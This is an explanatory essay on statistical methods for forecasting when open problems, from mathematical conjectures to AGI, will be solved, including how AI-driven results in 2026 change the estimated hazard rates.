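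Dividing solutions by problem-years gives the rate under which the observed record would have been most likely. At a constant rate k, the chance that a problem is still open after t years is e^(−kt), and the relative chance that it is solved at exactly that age is k × e^(−kt). Multiplying together the first expression for each of the two open problems and the second for each of the three solved ones gives k³ × e^(−320k), which is largest when k = 3/320. The estimate depends only on the number of solutions and the total number of problem-years.

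With only three solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.7% a year, which means an average wait of anywhere from 36 to more than 500 years. The precision depends mainly on the number of solutions, so adding a hundred unsolved problems to the list improves it little. With 60 solutions, the margin of error would be about a quarter of the estimate in either direction.

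### Drawing a survival curve

The calculation above assumes a constant rate. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, estimates a survival curve without that assumption. At each age at which a problem was solved, it takes the problems still open and under observation just before then, finds the share that remained unsolved, and multiplies the curve by that share.

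| Age at a solution | Problems still open just before | Share that remained open | Survival curve afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 40 years | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 100 years | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |

The problem that has been open for 50 years counts at ages 10 and 40, because it was still unsolved at both. It then drops out of the count without lowering the curve. The curve first falls to half or below at 100 years, which is the estimated half-life. The constant-rate method gives 74 years. With so few problems, the difference means little, and the last step of the curve depends on only two of them.

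The curve is also less sensitive to extreme cases. The honeycomb conjecture, about dividing a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, dates from 36 BCE at the latest, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. Adding it to the list cuts the constant-rate estimate from 0.94% to 0.17% a year, because it adds more than 2,000 problem-years but only one solution. But the survival curve would still cross the halfway mark at 100 years.

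A survival curve can also show whether the hazard rate is constant. The rate is constant if the logarithm of the share of problems still open falls in a straight line as they age. If the line flattens, old problems have a lower rate than young ones.

### Three studies of mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has the best data for this exercise because mathematicians often record when a conjecture was posed and usually agree on when it was settled. Three studies have tried to estimate how long conjectures stay open. The first two also forecast when P versus NP would be settled.

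In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland collected data for New Scientist on how long it had taken to solve 18 past problems, and estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Stephen Cook stated that problem precisely in 1971, 53 years before 2024, so about half of the 18 problems had apparently been solved within 53 years.

A reader soon commented on the magazine's website that the method looked only at solved problems, the same mistake that produced a 50-year mean in the example above. D. Bolton raised another objection in a letter to the magazine: a single distribution of waiting times assumes that the process behind it stays the same, but there are many more mathematicians than there were a century ago, and they have computers and more earlier results to build on.

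Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures to estimate how long conjectures take to resolve. They could not date 16, which left 144. Mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of these by January 2012, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures, with new ones appearing at a growing pace, and looked for distributions of waiting times that would reproduce the real list. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, or a mean wait of 100 years, fit the real list well.

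Hisano and Sornette also tried three distributions in which the hazard rate changes with age. These fit the data too, and the data were not enough to distinguish between the four, even though their means are very different. The constant rate has a half-life of 69 years and a mean of 100. A lognormal distribution has nearly the same half-life, 67 years, but a mean of 137. An inverse Gaussian has a half-life of 60 years and a mean of 72. The fourth distribution has such a long tail that its mean is infinite. Hisano and Sornette chose the constant rate because it was the simplest model, and they say in the abstract that there is too little data, from a process that has changed too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion. A version of the paper appeared in a mathematics magazine a year later as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

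The research group AI Impacts made its own list in 2014 from conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and updated it in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a Kaplan–Meier curve that closely fits a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years. The page's summary rounds this half-life to "about 100 years". Hisano and Sornette's figure looks the same but is a mean, and at a constant rate the half-life is only 0.69 times the mean, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. In the table, the figures for the first study assume a constant rate and a half-life of 53 years.

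| Study | Problems | Half-life | Hazard rate | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 18, all solved | 53 years | 1.3% | 12% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 144, of which 60 solved | 69 years | 1.0% | 10% |
| AI Impacts | Conjectures on Wikipedia, solved and open | 117 years | 0.6% | 6% |

The last two studies drew on the same encyclopedia, so part of the gap between them probably comes from the fitting. AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its survival curve with a spreadsheet function that weights every point on the curve equally. The few conjectures that lasted for centuries therefore influence the line as much as the many that lasted for decades. The fit also leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there and zero has no logarithm.

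### The 41% forecast

Hisano and Sornette forecast a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They thought this made the original 50% estimate rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. Their 41% is too high even if their rate is right.

The paper describes the 41% as combining the 0.01 rate with growth in the number of mathematicians. But a constant rate with no growth at all gives exactly this figure for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024:

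1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%

That is the right answer to a question somebody might have asked in 1971. By 2012, the problem had been open for 41 years, and no solution could still turn up in them. Those years account for 34 of the 41 percentage points. Only the remaining 12 years counted:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 1 − e^(−0.12) = 11%

The mistake is easy to make because a survival curve starts when someone poses a problem, and forecasters usually make their forecasts much later. A forecaster can correct for this by dividing the share of problems that last until the target date by the share that last until the date of the forecast. Here, 59% of problems would last 53 years and 66% would last 41, so P versus NP, already open for 41 years, would have a 59 / 66 = 89% chance of still being open in 2024.

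The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has left P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The failure of the forecasts is only weak evidence against them, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Someone who had thought the 50% and 11% forecasts equally credible should now favor the lower one by less than two to one.

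### A rate with no memory

At a constant hazard rate, a problem's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to stay open. If the rate is 1% a year, a conjecture has a 9.5% chance of being solved in the next ten years, whether it is new or has been open for 300 years. Radioactive atoms behave the same way, since an atom's chance of decaying in a given period doesn't depend on how long it has existed.

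The forecast date therefore keeps moving. In a poll about P versus NP, published in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, Fortnow answered, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." In a Poisson process, events arrive at random at a constant average rate. His answer meant 2068 in 2018 and would mean 2076 now. A forecast that stays the same distance away is consistent if nothing in the meantime has changed the rate, though people often mock such forecasts.

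The assumption is harder to accept for a single problem whose rate nobody knows. If good mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for 300 years, it is probably harder than one posed last spring, so its age should lower the forecast.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The rule of thumb used earlier for Fermat's last theorem allows for this. For a problem of unknown difficulty that has been open for T years,

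chance of a solution in the next t years = t / (T + t)

P versus NP has been open for 55 years, so its chance of being solved in the next ten is 10 / 65, or 15%. The median remaining wait always equals the problem's current age, which here means another 55 years. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long waits.

One argument for the formula comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you come across a problem at a random moment in its lifetime, the share of the lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The problem will last at least t more years only if that share is below T / (T + t), which has probability T / (T + t). Gott applied the argument to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old, and predicted it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

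*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes larger tests. When Gott published the method in 1993, he applied it to the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% confidence ranges. The ranges also held for 94% of 313 world leaders. But they are so wide that this success is not very impressive. They run from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it, or from 17 months to more than 2,000 years for P versus NP.

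Good calibration also doesn't make an estimate useful, as Ord shows with human lifespans. Suppose someone guesses, once in each year of every person's life, that the person's remaining years will equal their current age. Half of those guesses will be too high and half too low, regardless of when people die. Yet the guesser would predict five more years for a five-year-old and 90 more for a 90-year-old. A life table is just as well calibrated and far more accurate.

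Gott's argument assumes that someone encounters a problem at a random moment. This usually isn't true of people who follow a field, because they hear about problems early. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, applied the argument to themselves. Regan learned of the problem in 1979, when it was eight years old, so the formula would have given him 75% confidence in a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within weeks or at most months of its publication, so the formula would have put the chance of it staying open until 2019 at roughly one in a thousand.

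#### The link to Laplace

Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule of succession gives almost the same formula. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn, with replacement, when every proportion of black to white balls is equally likely at the start. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 / (n + 2). If each year is a draw and a solution is a black ball, a problem that has been open for 55 years has a 1 in 57 chance, or 1.8%, of being solved in the next year.

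The answer depends on the unit of time, however. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one draw gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly draws gets 10 / 21, or 48%. The estimates differ because Laplace's rule starts by assuming an even chance of an earthquake in the first unit, whether that unit is a year or a decade. As the units get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is t / (T + t) with T and t both equal to ten.

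Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, but warn that it works badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. The formula implicitly adds one imaginary success to the record so that the calculation gives a sensible answer, and this assigns very low rates little probability from the start. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly criticizes the original rule, which typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on a reference class or common sense.

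A simple way to do this is to add A imaginary years of failure to the problem's age, which changes the formula to t / (A + T + t). With A = 100, the hazard rate for a new problem starts at 1% a year, roughly the rate in Hisano and Sornette's list, and declines as the problem ages. The table gives the chance of a solution within the next ten years.

| Time the problem has been open | t / (T + t) | With 100 imaginary years added | Constant rate of 1% |
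|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 years | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 55 years | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 years | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| 350 years | 3% | 2% | 10% |

The methods disagree most about young problems, which include nearly every open problem in alignment. For a ten-year-old problem, the unadjusted formula implies a 50% chance of a solution within the next ten years, but the only evidence for this is that nobody solved it in the first ten. The forecast comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, so a forecaster who quotes it should have a reason to expect problems of this kind to be solved quickly.

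The choice of start date matters for young problems too. Lipton and Regan note that one could date P versus NP to Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann instead of to Cook's paper. Using the earlier date lowers the ten-year figure from the unadjusted formula only from 15% to 12.5%. But if a problem could be dated to either five or twenty years ago, the figure is 67% with the later date and 33% with the earlier one. A constant rate avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the problem's age.

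### Why the hazard rate can fall with age

Both approaches can be right, one about individual problems and the other about a mixed list of them. Imagine 100 new problems, half easy and half hard, where nobody can tell which are which. Each easy problem has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, and each hard problem has a constant rate of 0.5%.

| Years since they were posed | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Average hazard rate of those left |
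|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 7 | 45 | 1.7% |
| 50 | Fewer than 1 | 39 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.5% |

The average rate falls by a factor of ten over the century, though no problem has become harder. People solve the easy problems first, so those left are mostly hard. For a single problem of unknown difficulty, the same numbers describe how a forecaster's beliefs should change. If the problem is still unsolved after 20 years, the chance that it is easy has dropped from 50% to 13%.

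Things that have lasted a long time often go on to last a long time, a tendency called the Lindy effect. Ord's main point is that a mixture of things with different constant rates of ending is enough to produce it. Each radioactive isotope decays at a constant rate, but a sample of many different isotopes decays more and more slowly as the short-lived ones disappear. If the possible rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average rate of the survivors eventually approaches 1 / T, the rate implied by t / (T + t).

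This effect has a limit. In the example, the average rate levels off at 0.5% because no problem has a lower rate. A forecaster who is certain that a problem's rate is above some minimum should lower the forecast with age only until it reaches that minimum. Applying t / (T + t) to very old problems requires assuming that the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

The effect can persist even when progress is steady. Suppose each problem's hazard rate rises in proportion to its age, as results accumulate, but nobody knows how steeply. Ord shows that the share of problems still open then falls, in the long run, as 1 / T². For a 55-year-old problem, the chance of a solution in ten years is 1 − (55/65)², or 28%, compared with 15% from the simpler formula. The expected remaining wait still grows as the problem ages, because the rate is probably rising slowly if the problem has stayed open for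 a long time. The effect disappears only if each problem's rate grows much faster, at an exponential pace. In another of Ord's models, a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it reaches zero. The median remaining wait is then three times the current age, and the ten-year chance for the same problem is 8%.

Lipton and Regan saw how forecasts from a single constant rate differ from those of Gott's argument. For a conjecture that has been open for 87 years, Gott's argument gives a 75% chance that it stays open for at least another 29 years. A constant 1% chance of resolution each year gives a slightly lower figure, and the disagreement widens with age. For a conjecture that has been open for 300 years, the chance of lasting another 50 is 86% by Gott's argument and 61% at the constant rate.

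They observe that Hisano and Sornette's model is based on data while Gott's argument is generic, which is a good reason to start from the list when the problem is a famous conjecture. The AI Impacts curve also stays close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no strong sign that old conjectures are solved at much lower rates. This could mean that famous conjectures differ less in difficulty than problems in general, since a conjecture solved within a year rarely becomes famous. It could also mean that the remaining conjectures get harder while the number of mathematicians working on them grows, and the two effects cancel out. We can't tell from the curve which explanation is right.

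### What the lists leave out

Both Wikipedia studies describe problems that somebody thought worth recording. Most questions mathematicians pose never get a name or an encyclopedia entry, and those that do differ from the rest in ways that distort the base rate.

The largest gap in such a list is problems that were solved quickly. If a student answers a question within two years, it becomes a theorem in a paper and nobody lists it as a conjecture. Hisano and Sornette think their list probably misses many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Suppose the toy list at the start of this section had missed three problems solved after 2, 3 and 5 years. Including them would give 6 solutions in 330 problem-years and nearly double the rate, to 1.8%.

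Hisano and Sornette responded by dropping every conjecture with a waiting time, or an age if still open, of less than 20 years, where the gaps are worst. Dropping cases isn't enough by itself. Suppose a list includes only problems that have been open for at least 30 years. The toy list then loses its ten-year case, and dividing the two remaining solutions by the remaining 310 problem-years gives a rate of 0.65%. But a problem solved in its first 30 years could not have entered the list, so those years shouldn't count for the four problems that remain. Starting each clock at 30 leaves 10 + 70 + 20 + 90 = 190 problem-years and raises the rate to 1.05%.

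The same mistake affects Dan Mayland's base rate of one solution in about 700 problem-years for the Millennium problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 because they were still open, so none could have been solved before then. Counting from 2000 gives one solution in about 150 problem-years. This raises the estimated chance of solving at least one of the remaining six within fifteen years from 12% to about 45%. Neither figure is reliable, because both rest on a single solution, but the second uses the correct period.

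Forgetting can also push the estimate the other way. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it. A question that nineteenth-century mathematicians posed, never answered and then forgot adds no problem-years to the list, so the rate comes out too high. Very recent solutions may also be overrepresented because they are in the news.

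Young open problems are missing too. The full list had 84 open conjectures, and 80 remained after Hisano and Sornette removed everything under 20 years, so at most four were younger than that. If mathematicians had been posing conjectures at a rate growing by 2% a year and solving 1% of the open ones each year, about 45% of the open ones should have been under 20 years old. Conjectures apparently get onto such a list only after decades of failed attempts to settle them.

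#### More problems every decade

Because the number of new problems grows over time, looking only at solved ones also makes the typical wait seem too short. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures in their list grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. Only problems posed long ago can have had long waits, and there were few of those. With a hazard rate of 1% a year and 2% growth, the solved problems in a complete list would have an average wait of 33 years, though the true mean wait is 100.

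Including the open problems removes this bias, and the growth even provides a rough way to check the rate. If the numbers of solved and open problems both grow by 2% a year, each year's new solutions equal 2% of all past solutions. They also equal the hazard rate times the number of open problems. The hazard rate must therefore be

0.02 × solved / open = 0.02 × 42 / 80 = 1.05%

This is close to the 1% from the simulations. With the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures, the same calculation gives 1.4%, so how recent problems are treated changes the answer by about a third.

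The assumption of steady growth holds only approximately. In the same data, solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, faster than new conjectures. Some of this is expected because solutions lag behind problems when a list begins, but mathematicians may also have been getting better at solving them, or more people may have been trying. A constant rate doesn't account for such changes in effort.

These biases don't all push in the same direction, and nobody has measured them well enough to know the net effect. Some of them also matter less when the problem being forecast was selected in the same way as the problems on the list. P versus NP became famous by resisting solution, so a list of famous conjectures is a fair comparison for it. The same list probably understates the chance that somebody will soon answer a question an alignment researcher posed three years ago, because that question wasn't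 selected for resisting solution.

### Lists fixed in advance

The cleanest way to avoid selective memory is to list the problems before counting how many get solved. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made such a list in *Measure is unceasing* (2023), using 206 conjectures from Wikipedia that were open in late 2022. To test Laplace's rule, Sempere used it to forecast how many would be solved, based only on each conjecture's age. The 90% ranges are 6 to 16 solutions in three years, 11 to 24 in five and 23 to 40 in ten.

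At a constant rate of 1% a year, the expected number is about 6 in three years and 20 in ten. At AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years, it is between 3 and 4 in three years and 12 in ten. It is hard to distinguish Laplace's rule from a 1% rate using the three-year count, but the ten-year count might be enough. The first check was due around the beginning of 2026, and Sempere doesn't seem to have published a result. AI has also made the results harder to interpret, because a high count in 2033 might mean that Laplace's rule accurately predicted the progress of human mathematicians, or that it overestimated their progress and AI solved the other problems.

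Sempere's list also has gaps, since it leaves out many conjectures about prime numbers, as well as conjectures without a substantial Wikipedia entry, which were hard to date and would be hard to track. But these gaps existed before anyone knew the results, so they can't favor problems that turn out to be solvable. Sempere also suggested a faster approach, taking Wikipedia's list as it stood in 2015 and counting how many of its problems have since been solved.

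Tests of AI systems now produce fixed lists much more quickly. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted from those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A news report that covered only the nine solved Erdős problems would have left out the 344 that the agent tried and failed to solve.

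These are success rates per attempt, so they don't convert directly into a chance per year. The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each to attempt, and trying again with the same system might add little, while using a better system might add a lot. In August 2026, three months after the DeepMind paper, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures, or 30%. A hazard rate estimated from centuries of human mathematics can't change that fast, because a few months of new results hardly affect the total.

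## Adjusting the rate for growing effort and for research done by AI

A hazard rate per year treats every year as equally likely to bring a solution. Suppose ten people worked on a problem from 2006 to 2016 and a hundred have worked on it since. The second decade contains 91% of the work. If a thousand people work on the problem over the next decade, they will do about nine times as much work as everyone before them. A yearly rate estimated from the past twenty years doesn't account for that increase.

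An effort clock avoids this problem by counting work instead of years. The most detailed example is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His method could also apply to other goals that a research field is deliberately pursuing.

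### Counting trials

Davidson treats research as a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success. If each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year.

He lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability instead. After considering reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, he favors a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. That means an even chance of success within the first 300 years. The calculation is almost the same as adding 300 imaginary years of failure to the record:

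16 / (300 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computation used to develop one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He counts percentage increases because of a standard economic model of research,

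dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects new work. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find as technology improves. As long as φ is below 1, the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 therefore improves the technology by the same percentage as going from 10,000 to 10,100. Davidson assumes that each such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI.

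To set the speed of this clock, he takes 4.3% a year as typical growth, which is the average for US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At 11%, the clock runs about two and a half times as fast as usual. The 64 past years count as about 159, and the next 16 count as about 40:

40 / (300 + 159 + 40) = 8%

The chance less than doubles because the faster clock also gives more weight to past failures. At any constant speed, this formula gives at most 16 / (64 + 16), or 20%. A forecast above 20% requires either effort to grow faster in the future than it did in the past or the clock to start at a later date.

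The computation clock gives higher figures because computing became cheaper while developers spent more on it. Davidson estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He assumed the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion by then.

Combining the clocks, with a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, gives him an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition. He deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI seemed to the goal, so the result is a starting point that later evidence should change.

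One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the method, called it useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson's report already addresses part of this complaint. The method amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort that the goal will require, so the trials don't have to be real events. A forecaster who finds "1 in 300 on the first trial" meaningless can instead say that the goal has an even chance of taking more than 300 years of ordinary effort, which is still a guess but one that other people can dispute.

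### When effort grows exponentially

The rule t / (T + t) has a simple form on an effort clock. Suppose the total effort so far is E, and that this total grows exponentially at a rate g. After t more years it will be E × e^(gt), so the future effort is E × e^(gt) − E. Using past and future effort in place of T and t gives

chance of a solution = (E × e^(gt) − E) / (E × e^(gt)) = 1 − e^(−gt)

The problem's age has disappeared. This is the formula for a constant hazard rate, and the rate equals the growth rate of effort.

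| Growth in total effort | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 18% |
| 4.3% a year | 35% |
| 11% a year | 67% |
| 35% a year (doubling every two years) | 97% |

The last row is suspect because it gives 97% for any problem, including impossible ones. The formula implies that each 1% increase in total effort adds roughly a 1% chance of success, whereas Davidson's central assumption for AGI starts at roughly 0.08%. The lists of mathematical conjectures suggest a figure in between. Their hazard rate was about 1% a year, so if effort on them grew at the typical 4.3% a year, each 1% increase added about a 0.25% chance of success.

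The formula is still useful as an upper estimate, and a young problem's start date matters less on the effort clock. If effort doubles every two years, the last ten years contain 97% of all the work, so it hardly matters whether somebody first posed the problem ten or twenty years ago.

To get a realistic figure, the forecaster can add imaginary years as before. For a ten-year-old problem with 100 imaginary years of ordinary effort, counting calendar years gives a chance of 10 / 120, or 8%, for the next ten years. If effort grows at 35% a year, each calendar year counts as about eight years of ordinary effort, and the chance is 81 / (100 + 81 + 81), or 31%, which is far above the calendar figure but far below 97%.

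### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate at which problems are solved. Across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while research productivity, meaning the progress per researcher, has fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

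If a forecaster in the 1970s had correctly predicted the number of chip researchers and scaled the rate of progress in proportion, the predicted rate would have been 18 times too high, because the extra researchers were needed just to maintain the old pace. A historical rate per year may therefore already include the benefit of ordinary growth in effort, offset by the growing difficulty of the work. Raising that rate because a field has been expanding at 4% a year would count the growth twice. Only growth above the usual pace justifies a higher rate, and if a field stops growing, its rate should fall.

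Chip density is an imperfect guide to open problems. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so a doubling from a million components counts the same as a doubling from a thousand. Progress on a conjecture has no such scale, and one new idea can settle it. But the finding still shows why it is a mistake to treat a burst of AI labor as a permanent multiplier on the rate of progress.

Suppose a field has done 100 units of work, its total work grows by 4% a year (about 4 units at first), and its hazard rate for a given problem is 1% a year. The chance that it solves the problem within ten years is 10%. Now suppose AI raises the annual work to 40 units from the start and keeps it there. If the rate were proportional to annual work, it would be ten times as high, and the chance would be 63%. If the rate is instead proportional to the percentage growth in total work, the chance is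 33%. Total work grows only fivefold over the ten years, from 100 units to 500, and the yearly growth falls from 40% in the first year to less than 9% in the tenth.

This calculation assumes that AI supplies more of the same kind of work. If it also tries approaches that people would never have had time for, history is a poor guide to its productivity. Recent results in mathematics provide some direct evidence.

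### How much faster did mathematics become?

By late 2026, AI had settled hundreds of open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. To calculate a rate from these successes, a forecaster needs to know how many problems AI tried and how they were chosen.

#### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and a public website tracks which remain open, so they have become a common test for AI. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The size of that collection matters for forecasting, because one success in ten problems would imply a much higher success rate than one in five hundred.

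Google DeepMind's 9 solutions from 353 attempts at Erdős problems give a usable rate of 2.5%. This average may be too high for a problem that many experts have already attempted, because some Erdős problems are famous but others have had little attention. A problem can also be listed as open because nobody has noticed the solution. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash after its researchers promoted GPT-5 breakthroughs that turned out to be answers the model had found in existing papers.

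#### The AI gold rush

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. They used an AI model to find papers whose authors disclosed using AI, and 1,712 of these described a substantive contribution, such as help with a proof. The share of all papers describing such a contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August.

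The 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems. According to the papers' own descriptions, 510 (71%) were fully resolved, 93 were partly resolved, 103 were still open and 11 were unclear. The 71% isn't a success rate, because researchers who try a problem with AI and get nowhere usually don't write a paper about it, so the sample misses most failures.

The records also need checking. The oldest conjecture listed as resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result since the 1950s. Neither was open in 2026. Some conjectures seem to appear twice because two papers addressed them. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody has independently verified the resolutions, and they are still checking the AI's classifications by hand.

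The study is more useful for showing where mathematicians use AI. It found substantive use in 11.7% of papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, but only 2.2% in the analysis of partial differential equations, the field that includes Navier–Stokes. A forecaster therefore has more reason to assume that people will soon try AI on a combinatorics problem than on one about partial differential equations. A problem's age is a weaker guide to whether people will try AI on it. Of the 329 records with a known date, 92 concerned problems from before 2000 and 36 concerned problems posed in 2026.

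#### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Calculating an AI's success rate on open problems requires knowing how many it tried, including the ones it failed to solve. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 per solution but no count of failed attempts. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) later repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%.

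The October release came with a denominator. OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems and said that it had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give further details:

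- OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234. Another 27% were solved in special cases.
- For 42% of the problems, there was a complete proof that a computer could check.
- An average result used about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive chatbot plan, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.
- The solved problems included 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI.

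The success rate was 9% counting any progress and 6% counting only full solutions. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The August rumor gives a third rate for the company's models, 2%. The choice of problems could account for much of the difference between these rates.

Some of the results also depend on one another, so their number overstates how many are independent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper's argument and the construction that two others relied on. Another paper studies which equations have solutions in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the release.

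| Sample | Denominator | Reported solved | How problems got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Erdős test | 353 problems attempted | 9 (2.5%) | DeepMind ran its agent on them |
| Jin and colleagues | 717 records in published papers | 510 (71%) | Somebody wrote a paper and disclosed using AI |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems attempted | About 234 (6%) | OpenAI gave them to its model |

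#### What this implies for the next problem

At a historical rate of 1% a year, mathematicians would need about six years to solve 6% of a list. If a sweep like OpenAI's also solved 6% of the remaining problems each year, the total rate would be about 7% a year, or seven times the old one. Seven is a reasonable central multiplier for a mathematical problem like those on OpenAI's list, but it depends on AI continuing to improve.

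Running the same model a second time would solve a smaller share of the problems it attempts. Suppose that 10% of the problems are within a model's reach and that it solves 60% of those on its first attempt, so it solves 6% overall. Only 4.3% of the remaining problems are within reach, so a second attempt would solve 2.6% of them. If OpenAI's model tried a problem in October and failed, a forecaster should lower their estimate of the chance that a similar model will solve it.

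Better models can more than make up for this. On the 492 number-sequence conjectures, the success rate rose from 9% to 30% in three months. The list stayed the same, so this is better evidence of a change than the headline totals. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have sorted into tiers of significance. A forecaster could use the success rate for the relevant tier instead of an average that easier problems might dominate.

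The pace also depends on companies' choices. An advisory group of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. If it had agreed, the hazard rate for many conjectures could have fallen without any change in AI's abilities.

### Does the change carry over to alignment?

AI developers report that their models now do a substantial part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

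OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

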